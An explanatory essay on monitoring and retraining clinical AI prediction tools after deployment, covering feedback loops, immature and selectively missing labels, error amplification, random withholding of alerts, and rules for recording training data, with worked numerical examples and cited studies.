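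In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a real model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients and simulated clinicians treating more and more of the patients it flagged, with increasing success. The model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model never changed. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who deteriorates higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A hospital that took this drop at face value would switch off the model, even though the AUROC fell because clinicians had prevented the deterioration it predicted.

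Ansari and colleagues propose a correction. D is the event, A is an alert, and CE is the model's causal effect on the event rate, which is negative if the model prevents events:

true positive predictive value = P(D|A) − CE / P(A)

true sensitivity = 1 − P(D|no A) × P(no A) / (P(D) − CE)

Suppose 20% of patients trigger an alert. The event occurs in 25% of these patients and in 2% of the others, and the model has lowered the overall event rate by 2 percentage points (CE = −0.02). The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients.

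| | As recorded | Without the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 200 patients with an alert | 50 | 70 |
| Events among 800 patients without one | 16 | 16 |
| Positive predictive value | 50/200 = 25% | 70/200 = 35% |
| Sensitivity | 50/66 = 76% | 70/86 = 81% |

The correction adds the 20 prevented events back to the count for patients who had an alert. The tool was right about those 20 patients, but the uncorrected figures count them as errors.

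CE is hard to find because nobody can observe what would have happened without the model. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from the effect of the treatment and the change in the share of patients who receive it. If 10% of patients got early antibiotics before the hospital introduced the model and 20% get them now, and the antibiotics lower a patient's risk by 20 percentage points, then CE is 0.2 × (−0.2) − 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02.

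The effect of treatment is easy to get wrong because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients makes the treatment look useless or harmful. If the antibiotics lower the risk by only 10 points, CE is −0.01, and the correct positive predictive value is 30% rather than 35%. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, but many sepsis tools update their score throughout a hospital stay.

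### When the absence of an alert reassures

The correction assumes that the model affects treatment only through its alerts, so it treats the 16 events among patients without an alert as events that would have happened without the model. This assumption fails if clinicians take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine.

Suppose 8 of those 16 patients would have received antibiotics in time if the hospital had never installed the tool. Without the tool, there would have been 70 events among patients with an alert and 8 among the others, or 78 in total. The tool prevented 20 events and caused 8, so CE is −0.012.

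With this CE, the formulas give a positive predictive value of 31% and a sensitivity of 79%, but the true figures are 35% (70/200) and 90% (70/78). The correction understates the tool's accuracy because it counts the 8 events as failures of prediction, when those patients would have been fine if clinicians had ignored the tool. A more serious problem is that the net benefit of 12 events per 1,000 patients does not show that the tool harmed 8 patients.

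Ansari and colleagues simulated a missing alert that made treatment less likely in two of their four scenarios, and report that the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. So a mild violation of the assumption that a missing alert doesn't affect treatment may do little damage. But the assumption can also fail by design. In MASAI, one radiologist instead of two read scans that scored below 10, so the AI changed how the hospital handled most of the women it didn't consider high-risk.

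### Watching only the untreated patients

An alternative is to use only untreated patients, because treatment hasn't altered their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this is valid. The hospital has to compare patients with the same prediction, for example by checking whether the event still occurs in about 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30%. It can't rely on an overall error rate, because untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks.

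Even then, a doctor may leave a high-risk patient untreated because the patient looks well, which the model can't take into account. This makes the event rate among untreated patients too low. Feng and colleagues show that the hospital can still detect a change in the model's performance if this bias stays constant.

The method also has fewer untreated patients to draw on as clinicians come to trust the tool. If 200 patients have an alert, 80 remain untreated when clinicians treat 60% of them, but only 10 when they treat 95%. Feng and colleagues found in simulations that too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has got worse.

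Clinicians' actions can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and the order enters the record that the AI uses. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Its AUROC was 0.62 when researchers counted all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. An updated version's AUROC fell only slightly in a similar comparison, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. A hospital should therefore count only predictions made early enough to give clinicians new information.

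### A harmful model with good accuracy

An AI tool can harm patients while its measured accuracy stays good or even improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. The example concerns treatment rather than diagnosis, but the same thing can happen with any score used to decide who gets care.

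A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with a certain cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the best chance of surviving another six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and the model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. The hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

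The numbers below are invented, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours, alive at six months | 70 (treated) | 70 (treated) |
| Fast tumours, alive at six months | 40 (treated) | 25 (untreated) |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Fifteen more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. The prediction that patients with fast-growing tumours will do badly has helped to cause their bad outcomes. If the hospital had instead found a treatment that raised these patients' survival to 55%, the AUROC would have fallen, and someone might have proposed withdrawing the model.

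Calibration is more informative here. If the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 25% survive, something has changed. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, either it hasn't changed anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome, so good calibration isn't a sign of success either.

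The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a simple case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, and a change in AUROC or calibration can have many causes. Still, the simple case is enough to show that a hospital can't determine whether a tool is helping its patients by measuring the tool's accuracy after deployment. To find out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which only some clinicians, chosen at random, get access to the model.

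### Withholding the AI at random

A hospital could also make such a comparison a permanent part of its monitoring. The AI would run on every patient, but for a random share of them the hospital would save the output without showing it to anyone, so the output would not affect those patients' outcomes.

In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, 70 of the 200 hidden alerts would be followed by the event, compared with 50 of 200 alerts that clinicians could see. The hospital could calculate the actual positive predictive value, 35%, without estimating the effect of antibiotics. It could also check whether the absence of an alert reassures clinicians. If 16 of 800 patients without an alert have the event when the tool is on, but only 8 of 800 when it is off, the tool is causing harm that the correction would have missed.

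Random withholding would also show whether patients do better overall with the tool. The hospital would need about 2,750 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the event rate from 8.6% to 6.6%. Clinicians would have to know when the tool is off, because otherwise they might take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well.

Ansari and colleagues object that once a tool has become part of clinicians' work and the standard of care, withholding it may put patients at risk or unfairly deprive them of resources. In the example, the hospital could expect 20 additional events for every 1,000 patients without the tool. The objection is strong when a tool has a proven benefit, but much weaker for the many tools whose effect on patients is unknown, because patients might do better without them.

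A hospital can reduce the ethical problem of withholding the tool by doing so only for a limited period after introducing it, and by stopping early if one group does clearly worse. When an update arrives, the hospital could randomly assign patients to the old or the new version, so that all of them still have the tool. This would show which version is better for patients, but one version or the other would alter every outcome. Randomisation also does not shorten the delay before outcomes are known.

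## What late outcomes do to retraining data

AI tools go out of date as scanners, patients and treatments change. Developers can retrain them on recent cases, but those cases have the least complete outcomes. Wrong labels in them can do more than mislead readers of an accuracy report, because retraining on them changes how the next version scores every new patient. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, a perspective with examples from eye care, argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining. Much of the evidence on how retraining goes wrong comes from simulations.

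### Cancers labelled as normal

An immature label is one assigned before the outcome lag has passed. In the earlier example of a hospital that screens 20,000 women, radiologists find 75 of 100 detectable cancers. After six months, the hospital has learned of 4 of the 25 they missed. If the developer retrains the AI then, the other 21 enter the training data as normal mammograms. That number falls to 15 if the developer waits 12 months and to 7 if it waits 24. It never falls below 5, because the hospital never learns of 5 of the missed cancers.

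At six months, only about 0.1% of the "normal" labels are wrong, but all the wrong labels belong to cancers that the radiologists missed, which are the ones they most need a better tool to find. Suppose the 25 missed cancers all showed the same faint pattern, and 250 women had that pattern. The true risk for women with the pattern would then be 10%.

| Time of retraining | Known cancers among the 250 women | Risk the model learns |
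|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 1.6% |
| 12 months | 10 | 4.0% |
| 24 months | 18 | 7.2% |
| With complete outcomes | 25 | 10% |

The 75 cancers that radiologists found at screening have the right label almost from the start. Early retraining therefore trains the model well on cancers that radiologists already find, but also trains it to treat the faint pattern as nearly harmless. Real missed cancers are more varied, but the model would still underestimate their risk.

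### Waiting, dropping, weighting and timing

The simplest remedy is to wait two years before retraining. This cuts the wrong labels from 21 to 7, but the hospital has to keep using the old model in the meantime, even if it has bought a new scanner whose images the model reads badly.

The developer could instead retrain now and leave out every woman screened in the past two years. The labels are just as mature and the update arrives sooner, but the training data include no images from the new scanner. The developer would need to leave out the recent cancers as well as the recent normal results, even though a biopsy has confirmed the cancers. If only the normal results were dropped, every image from the new scanner would show a cancer, and the model could learn to treat the scanner as a sign of cancer.

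Weighting lets the developer use the recent cases. At six months, the hospital has learned of 16% of the missed cancers, so each known cancer counts as 1/0.16 = 6.25 cancers, and the four known cancers count as 25. The developer also has to subtract the extra 21 from the number of normal mammograms with the same pattern. The model then learns the correct risk of 10%.

Weighting increases variance. If the hospital happened to hear about three or five cancers instead of four, the model would learn a risk of 7.5% or 12.5%. At 12 months each known cancer counts as only 2.5, so one case more or less changes the risk by one percentage point. Weighting also assumes that cancers that surface early resemble the rest. But fast-growing tumours tend to surface first, so the weighted data might represent 25 fast-growing tumours and no slow ones.

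A time-to-event model predicts when a cancer will appear, rather than whether it will. It counts a woman screened six months ago as cancer-free for six months and treats the next 18 months as unknown. This uses all the data without treating a recent result as final. But the model can learn about the later months only from women screened earlier, so what it learns about slow cancers is still out of date.

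Time-to-event models also need the hospital to know when follow-up stopped. In the invented case, the first hospital doesn't know the woman has moved, so its records show her as cancer-free long after her diagnosis.

For breast screening, I would train mainly on women with two years of follow-up and add newer cases after about a year, using weights or a time-to-event model. At six months, four cancers are too few to represent 25. Missed strokes usually become apparent within days, so waiting a month or two has almost no downside.

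### Patients who never get an outcome

Some patients never get the test that would confirm or refute their diagnosis, so waiting longer won't provide a label for them. Developers often leave these patients out of the retraining data, and the model then learns only from patients whose outcomes are known. This is called the selective labels problem.

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) examined how missing outcomes distort a model's measured accuracy. They simulated 10,000 patients and a model with 75% sensitivity, then hid some of the outcomes in several ways.

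| Patients whose outcomes remain visible | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|
| A random half | 75% |
| Mostly patients whom the model finds hard | 63% |
| Mostly patients whom the model finds easy | 85% |
| All the healthy patients and half the sick ones | 75% |

Sensitivity is unaffected in the last row because the hidden patients are a random half of the sick, but calibration suffers. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and 50 of them disappear from the data, the apparent disease rate is 50/950, or 5.3%, rather than 10%. A model trained on these data would estimate risk at about half its true level.

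The researchers then used Stanford records and three models that predict the results of common blood tests. Doctors could use such a model to skip tests whose results are so predictable that the tests are unnecessary. The hospital never gets the results of skipped tests, so the remaining results come from the patients whose results the model predicted with the least confidence. In a simulated deployment, the AUROC measured on those patients was up to 20% too low.

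The proposed solution is to withhold the alert from a random share of patients, for example 5%, and count each of those patients 20 times (1/0.05). In the simulation, this recovered the true AUROC. It works because the hospital sets the 5% itself and so knows it exactly. The chance that a doctor ignores an alert would be much harder to estimate, because it may depend on things that nobody recorded.

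Corbin and colleagues tested the weights only for measuring accuracy, but a developer could also use them in retraining. Out of 1,000 patients who would have triggered an alert, 50 would have to represent all the others, which again increases variance. Those 50 would also get a blood test they probably didn't need. That burden is modest, but it would be high if the test were an MRI scan.

Sometimes the record contains the wrong outcome. Rastall's *AI on AI* describes an emergency doctor who mistakes a stroke for an inner-ear disorder and sends the patient home without an MRI. Unless the patient returns to the same hospital and a doctor connects the two visits, the record still lists an inner-ear disorder. A model trained on such records can't distinguish this patient from one who really had an inner-ear disorder.

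If doctors mislabel one scan in 20 at random, a model that learns from thousands of those scans can average out the errors and be more accurate than the doctors. Rastall, a neurologist who works with the Johns Hopkins Center for Diagnostic Excellence, therefore slightly overstates the problem in concluding that AI trained on standard records can never be more accurate than the health system that produced them.

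But doctors do not miss strokes at random. Suppose they miss half the strokes among dizzy patients under 50. The records then show half the true stroke rate for those patients, and training on more records of the same kind would only reinforce the model's wrong estimate. Rastall proposes building special datasets with verified diagnoses and long follow-up across several health systems. That would address the problem directly, but it is slow and expensive.

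### Labels from radiologists who saw the AI's output

A radiologist's report can serve as a surrogate label before the patient's outcome is known. But if the radiologist saw the AI's output before writing the report, the AI's errors can pass into it and then into the next version's training data.

In an invented example, a hospital's CT scans contain 100 faint lung clots a year. Version 1 of an AI tool flags 70 of them and misses 30. Radiologists working alone would find 80% of each group. With the AI, they find all 70 flagged clots, but they look less carefully when there is no flag and find only 15 of the other 30.

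| | Reported, of the 70 clots the AI flagged | Reported, of the 30 clots the AI missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Radiologists with AI | 70 | 15 | 85 |

The labels are more accurate overall when radiologists use the AI, so they would score better on a general quality check. But they are less accurate for the 30 clots that matter most for training version 2.

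Suppose those 30 clots share an appearance that occurs in 375 scans, so the true risk is 8%, and the tool flags any scan with an estimated risk above 5%. If version 2 were trained on labels from radiologists working alone, it would estimate the risk at 24/375, or 6.4%, and start to flag these scans. If it were trained on labels from radiologists who saw the AI's output, it would estimate the risk at 15/375, or 4%, and fail to flag them, as version 1 did.

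### Simulations of error amplification

George Adam and colleagues in Toronto use the term "error amplification" for this cycle, in which a model's errors corrupt the labels and retraining reinforces the errors. They simulated it twice with records from about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital.

If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch the patient from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the record. Unlike a false diagnosis that nobody corrected, this error changes what happens to the patient as well as the label, but in both cases the next model is trained on data that seems to confirm the mistake.

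Wrong predictions of death can account for a large share of the deaths in the retraining data when most patients would otherwise survive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die regardless of the prediction, and the model wrongly predicts death for 20% of the other 900. If doctors always act on the prediction and those 180 patients die as a result, the data will record 280 deaths, almost two-thirds of which resulted from the model's errors.

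Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, found that the false positive rate kept rising with repeated updates, while the AUROC stayed about the same. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but its cutoff for predicting death shifted, so it wrongly predicted death for more and more patients who would have survived, and a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the change.

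Updating the model over the years gave much better results than leaving it alone when the labels were clean, but when they were corrupted, a model left unchanged since 1997 did better than the updated one. Retraining on only the past year's data, normally a good way to keep up with change, was among the worst options. Keeping the original training data slowed the damage, as did having clinicians follow the model 50–90% of the time instead of always.

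Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared remedies in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. Flexible models deteriorated faster than simple ones when there were many false positives, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Standard techniques that limit this flexibility helped a lot. Statistical methods for finding individual wrong labels did poorly, and on a set of credit records none did better than chance. On the intensive care data, the most effective remedy was the crude one of leaving out every new patient whom the model had predicted would die.

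That remedy would be hard to use for missed diagnoses. Adam and colleagues say their results also hold if false negatives corrupt the labels instead. The equivalent remedy would be to leave out every patient the AI had cleared, which in breast screening means most of the data.

Having people catch errors looks more promising. In one comparison, the model started with a false positive rate of 20%. Having clinicians correct a random half of its errors preserved accuracy better than halving the false positive rate with a stricter threshold. The threshold removed only borderline errors, while the clinicians also corrected some high-confidence ones.

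Both papers focus on the worst case, in which clinicians follow every prediction, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the likely size of its effect. They also explain why a hospital can't rule out the problem before it starts using a tool. In a silent trial, clinicians don't see the AI's output, so its errors can't affect any labels.

AI that writes reports could contaminate the data more directly. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on real clinical text, then trained each new generation only on the previous one's output. In the radiology experiment, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200 by the fourth generation, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports. False reassurance tripled to 40%. No hospital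 would knowingly train only on AI-written reports, and in the study, mixing in real data while filtering for quality preserved much of the variety. But a developer can't control the mixture without a record of which reports AI wrote.

A result from outside medicine suggests how much human labelling might be enough. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a model that developers repeatedly retrain on a growing dataset. In each round, people label m new cases and the model labels k. If a round of training shifts the model's bias by at most δ from that of its training data, the total bias never exceeds:

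(m + k) / m × δ

Suppose δ is one percentage point in the share of mammograms that the model calls suspicious. The total bias then can't exceed 10 points if people label 2,000 of every 20,000 new mammograms, or two points if they label 10,000. The real bias may be much smaller. The formula assumes that the human labels keep the original standard, so readings by people who have seen the AI's output don't count as human labels.

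### When clinicians prevent the predicted event

Altered outcomes can spoil the training data too. A model that learns from enough patients whom an alert saved will rate people with the same warning signs as fairly low-risk. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this a self-negating loop. In Adam's simulations, false predictions of death create a self-fulfilling loop.

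Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated the effect with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They set the alert threshold so that the model always caught 90% of deaths. After one round of retraining, it had lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity.

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), an earlier version of the study, divided the data into ten periods. The researchers trained a model on one period, changed some outcomes in the next as if clinicians had used the model, and then retrained it. When clinicians in the simulation prevented just 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining. This raised the number of false alarms per 900 survivors from about 504 to about 657. The AUROC fell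 from 0.82 to 0.74.

The damage is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths. This may be partly because the simulation also included neglect. In 1% of the cases that the model correctly cleared, the patient died because clinicians had paid less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model. It catches 90, and clinicians save 5% of those, which is four or five patients. With a specificity of 0.44, the model also correctly clears 396 of the 900 who would have survived, and about four of them die from neglect. At this low rate of prevention, neglect corrupts almost as many labels as successful treatment does.

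One tool can contaminate the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that warns of kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a separate model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When warnings from the kidney model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the data. The death model had never been used on patients, but training it on the changed data gave it a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63.

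Real hospitals may see much smaller effects. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which predicts deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented a bad outcome. A rate of 10% best matched the tool's observed performance. In simulations based on these findings, each retraining changed the AUROC by less than 2%, though the changes added up over time.

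This estimate is more relevant to a similar ward tool because it starts from what happened after real alerts. But it comes from a conference poster about one hospital, and the retraining was still simulated. Across the two studies, the likely damage ranges from minor to severe.

Colacci and colleagues suggest leaving out patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, since the alert may have saved them. This may help the model rank patients, but it also removes all the ordinary false alarms. In the earlier monitoring example, 50 of 200 patients with an alert had the event, and 70 would have had it without the AI. If the developer drops the 150 patients who didn't have the event, the apparent risk after an alert is 100%, when the true risk without the AI is 35%.

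Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out all patients whose clinicians had acted on a prediction, and separately tried marking these patients in the new model's data. Neither approach fully restored the model's performance.

### What repeated retraining converges to

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains that if a risk score already guides treatment, replacing it with a newly trained score leads to wrong risk estimates. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes repeated retraining. In the simplest version of the analysis, the observed outcome is the sum of a stable part that doesn't depend on the model and a part proportional to the model's prediction.

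Suppose a group of patients has a 60% risk of deterioration without the AI, and clinicians respond to higher predictions with more treatment:

observed risk = 60% − 0.5 × predicted risk

| Version | Predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 45% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 41.25% |

Each version predicts the risk observed while the previous version was in use. The predictions swing above and below 40% by less each time and eventually settle there. At that point the model is perfectly calibrated, but the patients' untreated risk is still 60%. Before the predictions settle, version 2 predicts a risk of only 30%, so clinicians treat less and 50% more patients deteriorate than under version 1.

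The final model at least ranks patients correctly if treatment works equally well for everyone, but the ranking can reverse if it doesn't. Suppose one group has an untreated risk of 60% and responds well to treatment (a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.5), while a second has an untreated risk of 50% and hardly responds (0.1). Their predictions settle at 33% and 45%. The model then ranks the second group above the first, even though the second has a lower untreated risk and gains less from treatment.

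Hardt also proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the untreated risk. In the first example, the prediction fell by 30 points and then rose by 15, which gives the factor of 0.5. Adding half of version 1's prediction (30%) to version 2's prediction (30%) gives the untreated risk of 60%. The method requires clinicians to respond to the model the same way throughout. Radiologists in the lung clot study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected far fewer flags by the second year, so I wouldn't rely on the method in a hospital.

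A developer could first test whether the predictions alter outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing what happens. In a clinic, giving doctors random predictions would be unacceptable, but randomly hiding real alerts would serve a similar purpose. For event rates a and b in two groups of equal size, their formula for the minimum number in each group is:

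N = 3.84 × (2(a + b) − (a + b)²) / (2(a − b)²)

Suppose 35% of patients with a hidden alert have the event, compared with 25% of those with a visible one. With about 160 patients in each group, the test has only about an even chance of detecting that difference. An 80% chance would require about 330 in each group. Detecting differences of one or two percentage points would require thousands, so a hospital could easily have a contaminated dataset and no practical way to show it.

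### A case where retraining helped

Retraining works well when correct labels arrive quickly and the model hasn't influenced them. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, used records of 589,310 visits to an Australian emergency department. Their model predicts at triage whether a patient will be admitted to hospital. The outcome is known for nearly every patient, usually within hours. The researchers trained the model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the next six years.

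| | Never retrained | Retrained every six months | Retrained every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Average daily error in beds needed | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Average calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

Retraining nearly halved the bed error, and retraining twice as often brought no further benefit. Even with retraining, the error grew over the six years, partly because the pandemic changed who came to hospital.

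This was a simulation on past records, so no doctor or bed manager saw the predictions. If staff had used them, a patient with a reserved bed might have been more likely to be admitted, and the labels would then have depended partly on the model. The label also records what doctors decided, not whether the patient needed to stay. That is the right target for planning beds, but it would be another surrogate label for a diagnostic tool.

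### Rules for the training data

Four rules follow from these problems, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Store the AI's output beside each label, and whether anyone acted on it | Vaid and colleagues conclude that this may be necessary, but using such a record only partly restored performance in their simulations |
| Record where each label came from and how long follow-up lasted | Follows from the arithmetic of immature labels, but none of these studies tested it |
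| Keep a random set of cases that clinicians read without AI | Indirect: random withholding worked for measuring accuracy in Corbin and colleagues' simulation, and Taori and Hashimoto's formula shows why human labels limit bias |
| Correct old labels when late diagnoses arrive | Follows from the same arithmetic, but none of these studies tested it |

The stored output should cover every AI tool used on the patient, because the kidney model in the simulation damaged another model's data. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking which patients machine learning predictions have affected. A log such as MedLog would already contain most of this information.

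"No cancer" can mean that a biopsy was negative, that two years passed without a diagnosis, or that a radiologist saw nothing last week. Unless the database records which of these applies, a developer has to guess which labels are immature, whichever remedy they choose.

The cases read without AI have to be chosen at random, because clinicians who choose them will tend to pick unusual ones. Adam and colleagues suggest asking clinicians, for a random fraction of patients, for their opinion just before and just after they see the prediction. Either way, these cases need follow-up, because an unaided opinion is only a surrogate label.

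In the screening example, correcting old labels between six and 24 months would fix 14 of the 21 wrong ones. But some late cancers, including 82 of the 119 Swiss ones, showed no sign on the earlier images. Labelling those 82 images "cancer" is right if the tool is meant to predict who will develop cancer, but could teach it to flag normal tissue if it is meant to detect cancers on the image. The developer should therefore store the late diagnosis and the result of the re-reading separately, with dates, and keep the original label so that others can reconstruct each version's training data.

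Under US regulation, a manufacturer can commit to such rules in a predetermined change control plan, which it submits so that the FDA can authorise future updates in advance. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their effects. The protocol should explain how the manufacturer will collect new data, establish the correct answer for each case and keep test data separate from training data.

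The guidance covers AI devices of every kind, is not legally binding, and sets no minimum follow-up period before a case can be labelled negative. It also does not specifically require manufacturers to record whether the person who supplied a label had seen the AI's output. Manufacturers can add both requirements to their plans, and an authorised plan limits which updates they can make without a new submission. For a breast screening tool, the plan could state that a mammogram counts as normal only after two years without a cancer diagnosis.
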